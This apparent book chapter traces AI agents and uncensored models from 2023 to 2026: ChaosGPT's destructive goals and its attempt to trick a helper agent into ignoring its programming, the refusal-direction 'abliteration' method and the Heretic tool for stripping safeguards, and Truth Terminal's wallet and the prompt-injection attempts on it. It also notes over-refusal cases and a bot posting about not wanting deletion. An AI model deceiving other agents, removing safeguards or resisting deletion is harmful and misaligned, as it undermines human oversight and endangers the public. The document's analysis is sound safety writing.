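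The agents appealed to people partly because they seemed to produce a lot from very little. In the discussion thread *ChaosGPT*, the forum user who had asked for a machine learning expert was delighted that the program kept "churning out data like crazy", and approvingly called the result an echo chamber of AI thoughts. One of the thread's sceptics could not see how a "looped GPT" tool would produce anything good without constant supervision.

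Some people were uneasy about Auto-GPT before seeing how anyone would use it. *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a post on LessWrong, drew attention to the warning about continuous mode. It first considers whether mentioning the program might be harmful, and decides that it is not, because videos about it were already all over YouTube. Zellers had given much the same reason for releasing Grover in 2019. It is often a fair reason, but everyone except the first person to publish can give it, so it restrains nobody after that.

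The experts Kahn interviewed worried first about money, because OpenAI charged for every call to its models and a program that never stopped could run up a large bill. Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who first led the Allen Institute for AI, agreed that this was the most immediate risk, but said of such programs that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". Kahn also mentioned fraud, cyberattacks and automated misinformation, though by then someone had already given Auto-GPT a much worse goal.

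### What ChaosGPT did

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards published his code, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy ...". It lasts about 24 minutes and shows Auto-GPT running on a screen. The maker has remained anonymous.

The video begins with continuous mode on and the software's warning about it on the screen. The maker had named the agent ChaosGPT and described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* lists its five goals as destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos and destruction, controlling humanity through manipulation, and attaining immortality. The maker agreed to go ahead, and the program started.

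ChaosGPT's first plan was to find the most destructive weapons available to humans and work out how to use them. It searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, its next output was a plan to gain the power it needed to get such a weapon by manipulating people. It would do so legally, starting on Twitter.

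Later the program started a helper agent, also running on an OpenAI model, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then generated a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. According to Vice, this did not work either, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. The video ends without further progress towards the five goals.

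The Twitter account posted twice on 5 April. It first called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of one. It then said that humans were among "the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and had to be eliminated to save the planet. After a week, Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes and trends, counted over 160 likes for the first tweet and over 400 for the second. More than 119,000 people had watched the video by then, most of them after the press had reported on the project. On 9 April the account began asking well-known internet personalities to join its cause. It was still replying to people when Outlook Business wrote about it, and it advised one of them to keep something called "CounterChaosGPT" running.

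### Which model it used

The best evidence indicates that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, although several accounts suggest it used the newer and stronger GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Decoder, which described the set-up in more detail than other outlets, says the program used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service for developers. Vice reports that the helper agent was also GPT-3.5.

The confusion over which model ChaosGPT used probably comes from Auto-GPT's documentation, which described the software as "driven by GPT-4", although users could run it on other models. Outlook Business linked ChaosGPT to GPT-4 based on that description, and also mistakenly attributed Auto-GPT to OpenAI.

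If The Decoder is right, the same model accepted the goal of destroying humanity when it ran as the main agent but declined to research weapons when it ran as the helper. The main agent was playing a villain, and each of its actions, such as a web search or a tweet, was innocuous on its own. The helper received a plainer request for information about deadly weapons. That may explain the difference, though nobody has published the two agents' complete instructions.

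Whichever version it was, the model ran on OpenAI's computers and the maker needed an OpenAI account to use it, so the company could have stopped the agent by closing the account. Nathan Benaich, an investor interviewed by Kahn, thought people might one day be able to build such agents on free, open models as capable as GPT-4. An operator who had downloaded the weights would not need any company's permission to run the agent.

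### Why it achieved nothing

All the agents of 2023 failed at long tasks, including those with harmless goals. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 50-step task only 8% of the time. Real agents sometimes recover, but those of 2023 were bad at it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how one early error spreads through everything that follows and how agents repeat failed actions. GPT-4 completed only 14% of the tasks in WebArena, a test that used realistic websites. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) notes that success in such tests falls disproportionately as tasks get longer.

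*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gives the clearest picture of these failures. It tested four agents on tasks that an autonomous agent might need to do. One task was a targeted phishing attack, a fraudulent message designed to trick a particular person. One agent described the steps without carrying them out, and another got stuck looking for the Harvard logo. A third researched the wrong person and built an unconvincing website. The fourth guessed an email address and never made a website. When the task was to set up GPT-J, the open-weight model that Kilcher had used, the best agent completed part of it. The agents often misdiagnosed their errors, attributing them to a password when the fault was in their own code, and they were poor at delegating work to other agents. One agent ended up in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't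 finish.

Auto-GPT had the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) points out that Auto-GPT could not detect when it was stuck or off task, and proposes adding a second agent to supervise it. ChaosGPT's goals made this worse. An agent told to make money can check its balance, but a program told to destroy humanity cannot measure whether a Google search has brought it closer to that goal.

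It also had very little memory. The program could save notes to files, but the model learned nothing between steps. A developer on OpenAI's forum believed that only the helper agents held the program's findings, which would vanish when its maker switched off the laptop.

The program had more tools than the video suggests. According to The Decoder, it could browse the web, read and save files, talk to other agents and run code. Running code would be very useful to a skilled hacker, but the model was not one. The program had no money or access to anything dangerous, and it mostly searched and tweeted.

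Safety training also helped, but only partly. It made the helper refuse, even when ChaosGPT tried to persuade it, but did not stop the main agent from taking on the five goals. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) predicts that model training will often lead agents to refuse users with malicious intentions. An agent built on an uncensored model would lack even this protection.

### A joke, a stunt or a warning

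A user who posted the video on Auto-GPT's chat server wrote "This is not funny". Vice's reporter disagreed, at least for now, and The Decoder called the experiment macabre or entertaining, depending on one's point of view. The developer who had doubted ChaosGPT's memory also pointed out that anyone could now run an "evil" agent on a laptop. He was not frightened, because passwords protected most critical systems and AI had no particular advantage in breaking into them.

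The maker may have had any of several motives. Much of the material reads as satire, with a cartoonish villain and a verse, reproduced by The Decoder, that begins "I'm ChaosGPT, here to stay, Destroying humans, night and day". But the maker also set up a channel and a Twitter account under the same name, linked them and kept posting after the press took notice, which suggests a desire for an audience. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) suggests the maker was simply curious whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity. The video's title mentions the internet and memory, so the maker may also have wanted to demonstrate what the new agents could do, or to warn people about them.

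The maker could easily have had more than one of these motives, and left no explanation that settles the question. A sincere wish to kill everyone is the least likely, since someone with that aim would have had little reason to film and publicise the attempt. It is also unclear how much of ChaosGPT was automatic. The same developer asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" A person could have written some of the tweets, or picked the most striking of several runs for the video.

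### ChaosGPT as evidence about catastrophic risk

Within months, researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI were citing these programs. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, later the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited Auto-GPT to show that people could turn a language model with little or no agency into a system that pursues goals. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he argued that few people want to commit mass murder and that those who do usually lack the means. If a method of building a catastrophically dangerous AI became public, they would have the means, and "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He added that the systems of the time were not capable of causing one.

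*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls ChaosGPT "merely a warning", since it could not make long-term plans, hack computers or survive and spread, but also a glimpse of what more advanced systems might do. The same chapter makes a version of the unilateralist's argument, that the least cautious group may decide the outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states more categorically that one person who unleashes a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. It describes ChaosGPT as impotent but suggestive of what a stronger system might attempt.

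Some retellings make the episode sound more sinister than it was. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", and *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT circumvented safety barriers and tried to communicate with other AIs to harm humanity. The maker used OpenAI's ordinary service and typed in a name, a description and five goals. The model complied, which was a failure of its safety training, but accounts of the video describe no technical trick for bypassing a filter. The other AI was a helper that ChaosGPT had started itself, and the helper refused.

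The case does support the claim that someone will give an agent a destructive goal, which in this instance took six days. This is unsurprising with enough users. If 157,000 people try a program and only one in 50,000 would give it such a goal, the chance that at least one does is about 96%.

But someone who gives this goal to a feeble agent might not give it to a capable one. ChaosGPT worked as a joke only because it was harmless, and someone who runs it for an audience may have no wish for it to succeed. Hendrycks and his colleagues place the case under malicious actors. Their list of people who might release a dangerous AI includes the resentful, those who believe in accelerating AI at any cost and those who have grown attached to a chatbot, but not jokers or the curious. These two groups probably outnumber would-be mass murderers, and the danger they pose depends on whether they can tell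 when an agent has become capable enough to do harm.

ChaosGPT offers much less evidence about how a stronger agent would behave. Its turn to manipulation is less ominous given that its maker had listed manipulation among its goals, and its focus on nuclear weapons came from a Google search. Vice's and The Decoder's accounts of the video do not describe any attempt by the program to copy itself or resist being switched off, which *Superintelligence Strategy* warns its successors might do. That warning may be justified, but the evidence for it has to come from tests of more capable models.

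The forum developer's reassurance about passwords is no longer convincing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that a group, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, used agents based on the company's Claude model for cyber-espionage. By 2026, hobbyists were also running far more capable agents with software such as OpenClaw.

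## 2024 to 2026: removing refusals becomes quick and common

In 2023, people who wanted a model that rarely refused had to train one. Hartford deleted the refusals from a set of examples and trained a base model on the rest, while Qi and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on a few harmful examples. In June 2024, a group of AI safety researchers published a method that required no training.

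### The refusal direction

A language model represents the text of a request internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier researchers had found that some properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language, correspond to directions in this space. Shifting the activations along such a direction makes the property stronger in what the model writes.

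Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that controlled refusal. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. They did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma, with sizes from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

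The models at first refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers suppressed a single direction in each model, most of these refusals disappeared. Strengthening the direction made the models refuse harmless requests as well. One version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga, because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The researchers could also make the change permanent by altering the model's weights, so that anyone who ran it would get the same behaviour. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. Fine-tuning a model of that size had cost Lermen and colleagues up to $200.

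The models kept most of their other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of its original result. Scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, only on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Kilcher had used to defend GPT-4chan. Arditi and his colleagues suggest that the test's questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories come close to subjects that models tend to refuse.

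The method worked better on some models than on others. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen models complied with about 80%, while the altered Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when given Meta's standard written safety instructions.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complex than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. Pushing a model along any of them had a similar effect on how often it refused, but suppressing one left other parts of the refusal mechanism in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes related work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from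 refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful.

### Why the researchers published

Arditi and his colleagues published their code along with their paper, and they considered whether the paper would help people do harm. It was already widely known that fine-tuning could undo safety training, so they argued that their method only "marginally lowers the bar" and did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights. They also expected that risk to grow as models improved, and they wanted scientists to agree on how fragile the existing safeguards were so that policymakers could consider this.

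Their comparison with fine-tuning was fair for a skilled attacker, who could already do the same thing by other means, but they underestimated the effect on amateurs. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by this method in 2024 and over 6,000 by the end of May 2026. By then, these models outnumbered those on the site that people had altered in other ways, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

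Those totals do not measure harm, and the paper's share of the responsibility is hard to judge. Some of the people who used the method would have fine-tuned a model instead. Other researchers were close to the same discovery. Several groups had already found internal signals connected with harmful requests, and one had weakened safety training by removing parts of a network. If Arditi and his colleagues had not published, someone else might well have done so within a year or two.

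Arditi now feels "a bit torn" about uncensored models, he says in an article by Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. A Taiwanese news report on the article, by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, adds that he wants a middle course between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no limits. He would like researchers to study how people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

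### Abliteration

Hobbyists took up the finding quickly. According to the forum post *What does abliteration actually cost*, a developer known as FailSpy turned it into reusable software. People called the technique abliteration, a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate".

Maxime Labonne, who had written a guide to the technique, agreed with another reader in that discussion that a model which no longer refuses is not quite the same as an uncensored one. He said people could also use the technique to change other traits. He thought its main weaknesses were that it relied on a single direction, that there were too few good example requests, and that the altered model performed worse.

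The forum post measures that drop in an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. The model's maker described the work as "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation". The altered model scored 83.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 84.4% for the original, a difference small enough to be noise. On two versions of TruthfulQA, it scored 5.8 and 6.9 points lower than the original. The post's author suggests that abliteration may have made the model more agreeable and so more likely to accept popular answers, but did not test this.

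Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used 21,600 decisions under uncertainty to compare models before and after abliteration, and found that it also affected choices unrelated to refusal. Someone who downloads an abliterated model because the original would not help with a crime novel may also get a model that judges other matters differently, and would have no easy way to notice.

### Heretic

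Abliterating a model required an understanding of how it worked inside until November 2025, when Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic, a free program that automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) quotes the project's description of itself as "fully automatic censorship removal". Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this had once been a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do it.

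Weidmann calls safety training "censorship". He sees an AI model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, that people can use in many ways. He told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". According to 何, Weidmann also says that most of the demand for such models comes from legitimate research.

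He also objects to a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, deciding what is acceptable. He finds the resulting intellectual climate stifling and does not want to work in it. Hartford made a similar complaint in 2023, mainly about OpenAI's values being built into everybody's models.

Weidmann also argued to NPR that "there's too much power in AI". He believes that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". He is therefore preparing ways to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

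Unlike a search engine, which returns pages that other people wrote, a model composes an answer for the person asking and may encourage them. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that the tone of some abliterated models worried him more than the information they gave. He described a "bubbly persona" that congratulated the user on the idea of building a bomb.

The argument about power is stronger, because it does not depend on users behaving well. Limits that apply only to the public give an advantage to anyone who can escape them. But Heretic works only on open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones, by less than a year according to Bengio and colleagues. AI companies and the governments they work with would keep that lead whatever hobbyists did, so Heretic can narrow the difference in power only slightly. It also gives the same freedom to people who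 want to hurt others, and Weidmann responds that this is true of every tool.

Hartford published individual models, a step that others could copy, while Weidmann published the means of making them. This increased the number of people able to take that step, which is N in the formula for the unilateralist's curse.

### How many models, and who makes them

10a Labs counted uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. They searched for English, Chinese and Japanese terms that makers of these models commonly use, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into categories. About 30% were irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of training data for removing safeguards.

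At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original. Of these, 61% published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals. One of the busiest accounts had been fine-tuning models on data without refusals since January 2024, and another had used Heretic on 72 different kinds of model in 79 days.

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Weidmann released Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055 in those four and a half months. About 49% of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of the people who used fine-tuning.

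Heretic cannot account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, but people who used other methods or didn't name their method still published roughly 155 a month, compared with an earlier average of 89. Some of them may have used Heretic without saying so, since the makers of 21% of all originals didn't indicate how they had altered them. But there were also more good open-weight models to start from. Models based on Chinese ones, mostly Qwen, rose from 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and made up about half after that. 10a Labs attributes this shift to the wide availability of Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models.

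These counts are approximate. GPT-5 classified each candidate once, and nobody checked its decisions against a human's or estimated how many models it had missed. The study counts Hugging Face pages, so the same weights can be counted more than once. It leaves out other hosting sites, including the main Chinese ones, and models that people keep private. Most of these gaps would make the count too low, but classifier errors could make it too high or too low.

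### Redistributors and the failure of deletion

A newly altered model is often too large for an ordinary computer until a redistributor compresses it. Originals averaged 2.4 copies each, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by other people, or about nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged about two.

10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, most of whom never alter a model. Only 24% of producers also repackage models. There are about as many redistributors as producers, but three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. The largest account describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated system and has taken about 3,000 requests from the public so far. The second largest, which made 11% of the copies, picked models whose names or descriptions indicated that they were uncensored.

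The third account belongs to a student in Cyprus who is affiliated with the largest redistributor and has converted more than 26,000 models, a small share of them uncensored. The student probably didn't judge separately whether each one should be more widely available, and an automated system makes no such judgment. The unilateralist's curse concerns people who consider an action and overestimate its value, but much of the spread of uncensored models happens without anyone considering whether it is a good idea.

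Because redistributors copy models, deleting the original no longer makes a model unavailable. When Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan in 2022, the model survived because a few people had deliberately saved copies and put them elsewhere. By 2026, redistributors were routinely copying popular models soon after release, before anyone had reason to object. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 repackaged models, but other copies remained available.

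Even if every copy of an altered model disappeared, someone with Heretic could soon make a similar one from the original open-weight model, which its developer does not intend to withdraw. This ease of production also reduces the effect of any single release, because if one producer decides not to publish an altered model, somebody else may do so the same week.

10a Labs calls the redistributors the narrowest point in the supply and concludes that changes at a few of these accounts would reduce availability more than similar action against producers. That is probably true in the short term, but the effect might not last, because repackaging a model takes less skill than altering one and about a thousand other accounts already do it.

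### What people build with them

Most people use a model through an application built around it, so 10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 programs that used or recommended an uncensored model. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. Sexual role-play and fiction accounted for 92 programs.

They classed 411 of the programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards. They classed the rest as ambiguous because those could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% figure describes the programs' stated purposes, not how often anyone used them to commit a crime. The criterion about content that depends on the absence of safeguards is also broad. There was no category for clearly harmless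 programs, so a tool for summarising private documents would count as ambiguous.

Most of these programs seem to have very few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each, while Auto-GPT alone had more than 157,000. However, one criminal can still do serious damage with a program that has few stars.

People published about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic, as it became easier to run models at home. Heretic greatly increased the supply of uncensored models, but the people building on them apparently already had enough.

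Many of the programs used the same few models. Dolphin, the family of models that Hartford began to publish in 2023, powered 499 of the programs, or 30%. 10a Labs think Dolphin is so common mainly because it is convenient, since a popular catalogue of models for home use includes it by default. One person's decision about how a model should behave thus became the starting point for hundreds of other people's programs, and many of those people may simply have chosen the model that was easiest to install.

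### How often the models comply

The label "uncensored" is a claim by a model's maker. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested this claim on 20 altered models, chosen to cover the main families and sizes, and compared them with five unaltered ones. He gave each model 50 unsafe requests, including requests for help with fraud, election disinformation and discrimination. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

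GPT-5 graded the answers. To check its grading, Sokhansanj judged 300 of them himself, and in 99.7% of cases his judgment of whether the model had complied matched GPT-5's. 10a Labs quote a lower figure for the altered models, 74.1%, which comes from an earlier version of his study.

The unaltered models' average is high partly because one of them, a small version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%. The gap between altered and unaltered models was widest for direct requests for harmful instructions, such as fraudulent messages. Altered models complied with these more than three-quarters of the time, while unaltered models almost never did. The gap was narrowest for requests involving bias, perhaps because people who remove refusals care less about those requests.

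The size of an altered model made little difference to how often it complied. A model with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as one with 70 billion, so someone with a modest computer can run a model that refuses no more often than a much larger one. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were nonsense.

The test did not measure whether the models' answers were correct or useful, so a model that tried to help with a crime may still have given bad advice. Some of the requests concerned Chinese rules on social stability, which people in other countries may not consider a safety matter. That supports Hartford's point that no single set of limits is correct, though few people anywhere would defend the requests about fraud on those grounds.

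Sokhansanj also tried to measure how widely people used these models. He found 8,608 uncensored models and copies on Hugging Face up to September 2025, with about 43 million downloads in total. These were a small share of the site's more than two million models, and a single ordinary version of Qwen had 38 million downloads. Models from five accounts made up 61% of the downloads of uncensored models. One person may download a model many times, so the number of users is unknown and certainly much smaller than the number of downloads.

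### From hobby to business

In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Almost everyone who wanted an uncensored model still had to download one and run it themselves. A few companies have since begun to offer uncensored models over the internet, the way OpenAI offers ChatGPT.

Venice.ai grew directly out of the hobbyists' work. In 2023 Hartford wrote as a hobbyist defending his right to do what he liked with his own computer, and by 2026 Venice.ai was selling a product based on his work. The company paid him to make a version of Dolphin that, by its own account, refused only 2.2% of the requests in its test. Community redistributors made 73 copies of this version, as they would of a hobbyist's model, and 10a Labs found 77 programs on GitHub that used either the model or Venice.ai's service. The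 company sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also sells access to a model that someone altered with Heretic.

Abliteration, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025, is named after the technique. In September 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released the month before by the Chinese company Z.ai. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration's likely customers as developers tired of refusals. Many had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, researchers, defence contractors and content moderators.

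One of its founders, who gives his name as Devon, argues that security staff need to imitate criminals to prepare for them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes him as wanting to let defenders "move as fast as possible". In the same article, Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them to do harm. In a post that Gizmodo quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expressed alarm that an American company could sell "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation".

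Unlike Hartford or the users of Heretic, the company keeps its altered weights private. Customers can use the model only through the company's own computers, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company therefore keeps the controls that hobbyists give up when they publish, which makes its release easier to reverse than that of a free model on Hugging Face. It told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers a system for adding their own limits.

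Unlike Weidmann and most hobbyists, the company also has a financial motive to get more people to use its model. On 23 October 2026 it launched a cheaper version. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, points out that website owners around the world were hurrying that same week to repair two serious flaws in the programming language PHP before attackers could exploit them.

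## 2024 to 2026: agents with their own money

ChaosGPT had no money of its own. OpenAI charged for every step the program took, so it could run only while its maker kept paying. From 2024, some hobbyists gave their agents cryptocurrency, and a few tried to build agents that would earn enough to pay for their own computing. Such an agent might keep running after its operator lost interest, or even after the operator wanted it to stop.

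### What a wallet lets a program do

Banks require customers to prove their identity, which a program can't do. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no identity check. Anyone who has the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money. A program can generate a key in under a second and start receiving payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research initiative IC3, points out that people can open accounts without registering, that nobody can reverse a payment, and that software can set the rules for payments.

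An agent can also spend cryptocurrency on what it needs to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenRouter, which accepts cryptocurrency for access to AI models, and new services that rent out computers for cryptocurrency. Under a protocol called x402, a website can request a small payment and a program can pay it automatically. Most of these payments use stablecoins, which track the value of the US dollar. Two issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze coins and have done so to enforce sanctions, so the authorities can sometimes block an agent's access to its money.

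A wallet does not make an agent independent, because the person who runs the computer can usually read the key stored on it, take the money or switch the machine off. According to Coin Insider's *Crypto and AI Are Far From Meaningful Integration, IC3 Survey Concludes*, the survey found five popular claims false or unsupported, including the idea that a wallet gives an AI autonomy.

### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

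Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm's article about him in The Information. Dodge's *Slop World* gives the fullest account of how Ayrey came to build Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with its own money. In early 2024 he began having long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and found that with patient steering it would write strange things about sex, consciousness and oblivion. To free up his evenings, he connected two copies of the model and let them talk to each other automatically.

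Ayrey published about 9,000 of these conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Roughly a third of them drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two copies made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene image that circulated on shock sites in the early years of the web. Ayrey thought the joke might spread, and wrote a paper about it with Claude's help.

Ayrey then fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on his own conversations with Claude. He wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude without him, but a mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting model was something like a crude, attention-seeking teenage version of him. It wrote constantly about the goatse religion and also wrote messages about not wanting to be deleted. Ayrey had not chosen these traits,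 but he found them funny and gave the model an account on X.

*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the events, dates the account's first automated posts to 17 June 2024, while *Slop World* puts the launch in July. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among the first few dozen followers. In July he publicly asked the bot what it would do with some money. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot requested its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

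Three months later, on the evening of 10 October, the account posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user told it about Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new cryptocurrency that a stranger had created. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot on X whether it endorsed the coin, and twelve minutes later the account posted that it did.

GOAT was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a popular joke, which people buy in the hope that others will later pay more for it. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) explains that X was already full of bots that looked for popular jokes and promoted coins named after them. The AI agent's wallet eventually held about 1.93 million GOAT. On 20 October the price reached $0.52, which made the holding worth $1 million, and news of the first AI millionaire spread. The price then plunged when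 somebody noticed a spelling mistake in a post and concluded that a human had written it. Buyers evidently valued the coin because they believed an AI was running the account. Within days the price recovered and reached $0.85.

GOAT's market value peaked at $1.3 billion, according to *Slop World*. Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Market value here is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. If someone issues a billion coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar, the coins are worth a billion dollars on paper, but nobody would pay that much for the rest. The bot's wallet held only about 0.2% of all GOAT.

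Fans and scammers then created thousands of tokens in the bot's honour. Many sent some to its wallet, hoping the bot would mention them and push up the price. One person threatened to throw the bot into a bath with a microwave, and the account posted about a token in response. A hacker in Australia broke into Ayrey's accounts and used them to cheat people who bought tokens. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges about cryptocurrency. He later sold the Fartcoin holdings privately, on condition that they be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*.

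### How much the bot did by itself

Andreessen and his business partner helped spread the idea that the bot acted alone. Their *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) introduced it as an autonomous chatbot that generated its own posts. Qu and colleagues later described it as managing a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

Ayrey, not the bot, managed the wallet. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports his statement that he did so and would leave its holdings alone until he had set up a legal body to look after them. Andreessen's bitcoin had also gone to a wallet that Ayrey controlled. Daily Dot looked into that transfer and could not tell whether the bot had any connection to the receiving wallet, but found that whoever controlled it had moved most of the money through several others.

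Ayrey said that the bot wrote all of its posts. But he told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he chose among the continuations the model produced and steered it towards the more novel ones. Lazar adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and decided which messages the bot would answer. The public therefore saw only what Ayrey let through, and an account run this way will seem wittier and more purposeful than the same model would without an editor.

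Ayrey also had money at stake. By late October he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000. He said that other people had given him the coins, and that he had not traded since the price rose sharply because it would be unfair when he knew so much about how the bot worked.

Ayrey's control protected the money. Many people sent the bot messages designed to trick it into transferring funds to them, a technique known as prompt injection. Lazar points out that this was futile, because the bot could act only through Ayrey. An agent with direct access to its wallet would not have had this protection. Lazar also cites research suggesting that agents are easier to trick than the models they run on.

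Ayrey has tried to make the bot more independent, and wanted it to become a "sovereign, independent entity" in 2025. According to CryptoRank, a review concluded that he was legally responsible for its wallet and intellectual property, and he set up a foundation that can hire staff and buy computer chips on its behalf. But the foundation signs contracts through human custodians, so people still make the binding decisions.

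### What Truth Terminal suggests about later agents

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, accepts that a person stood behind every transaction, but he sees the episode as a preview of an economy with many agents. Markets, laws and customs developed around people and their particular strengths and weaknesses. Truth Terminal behaved more like an internet troll than the cold calculator economists might have expected, and Lazar expects later agents to be varied and just as hard to predict.

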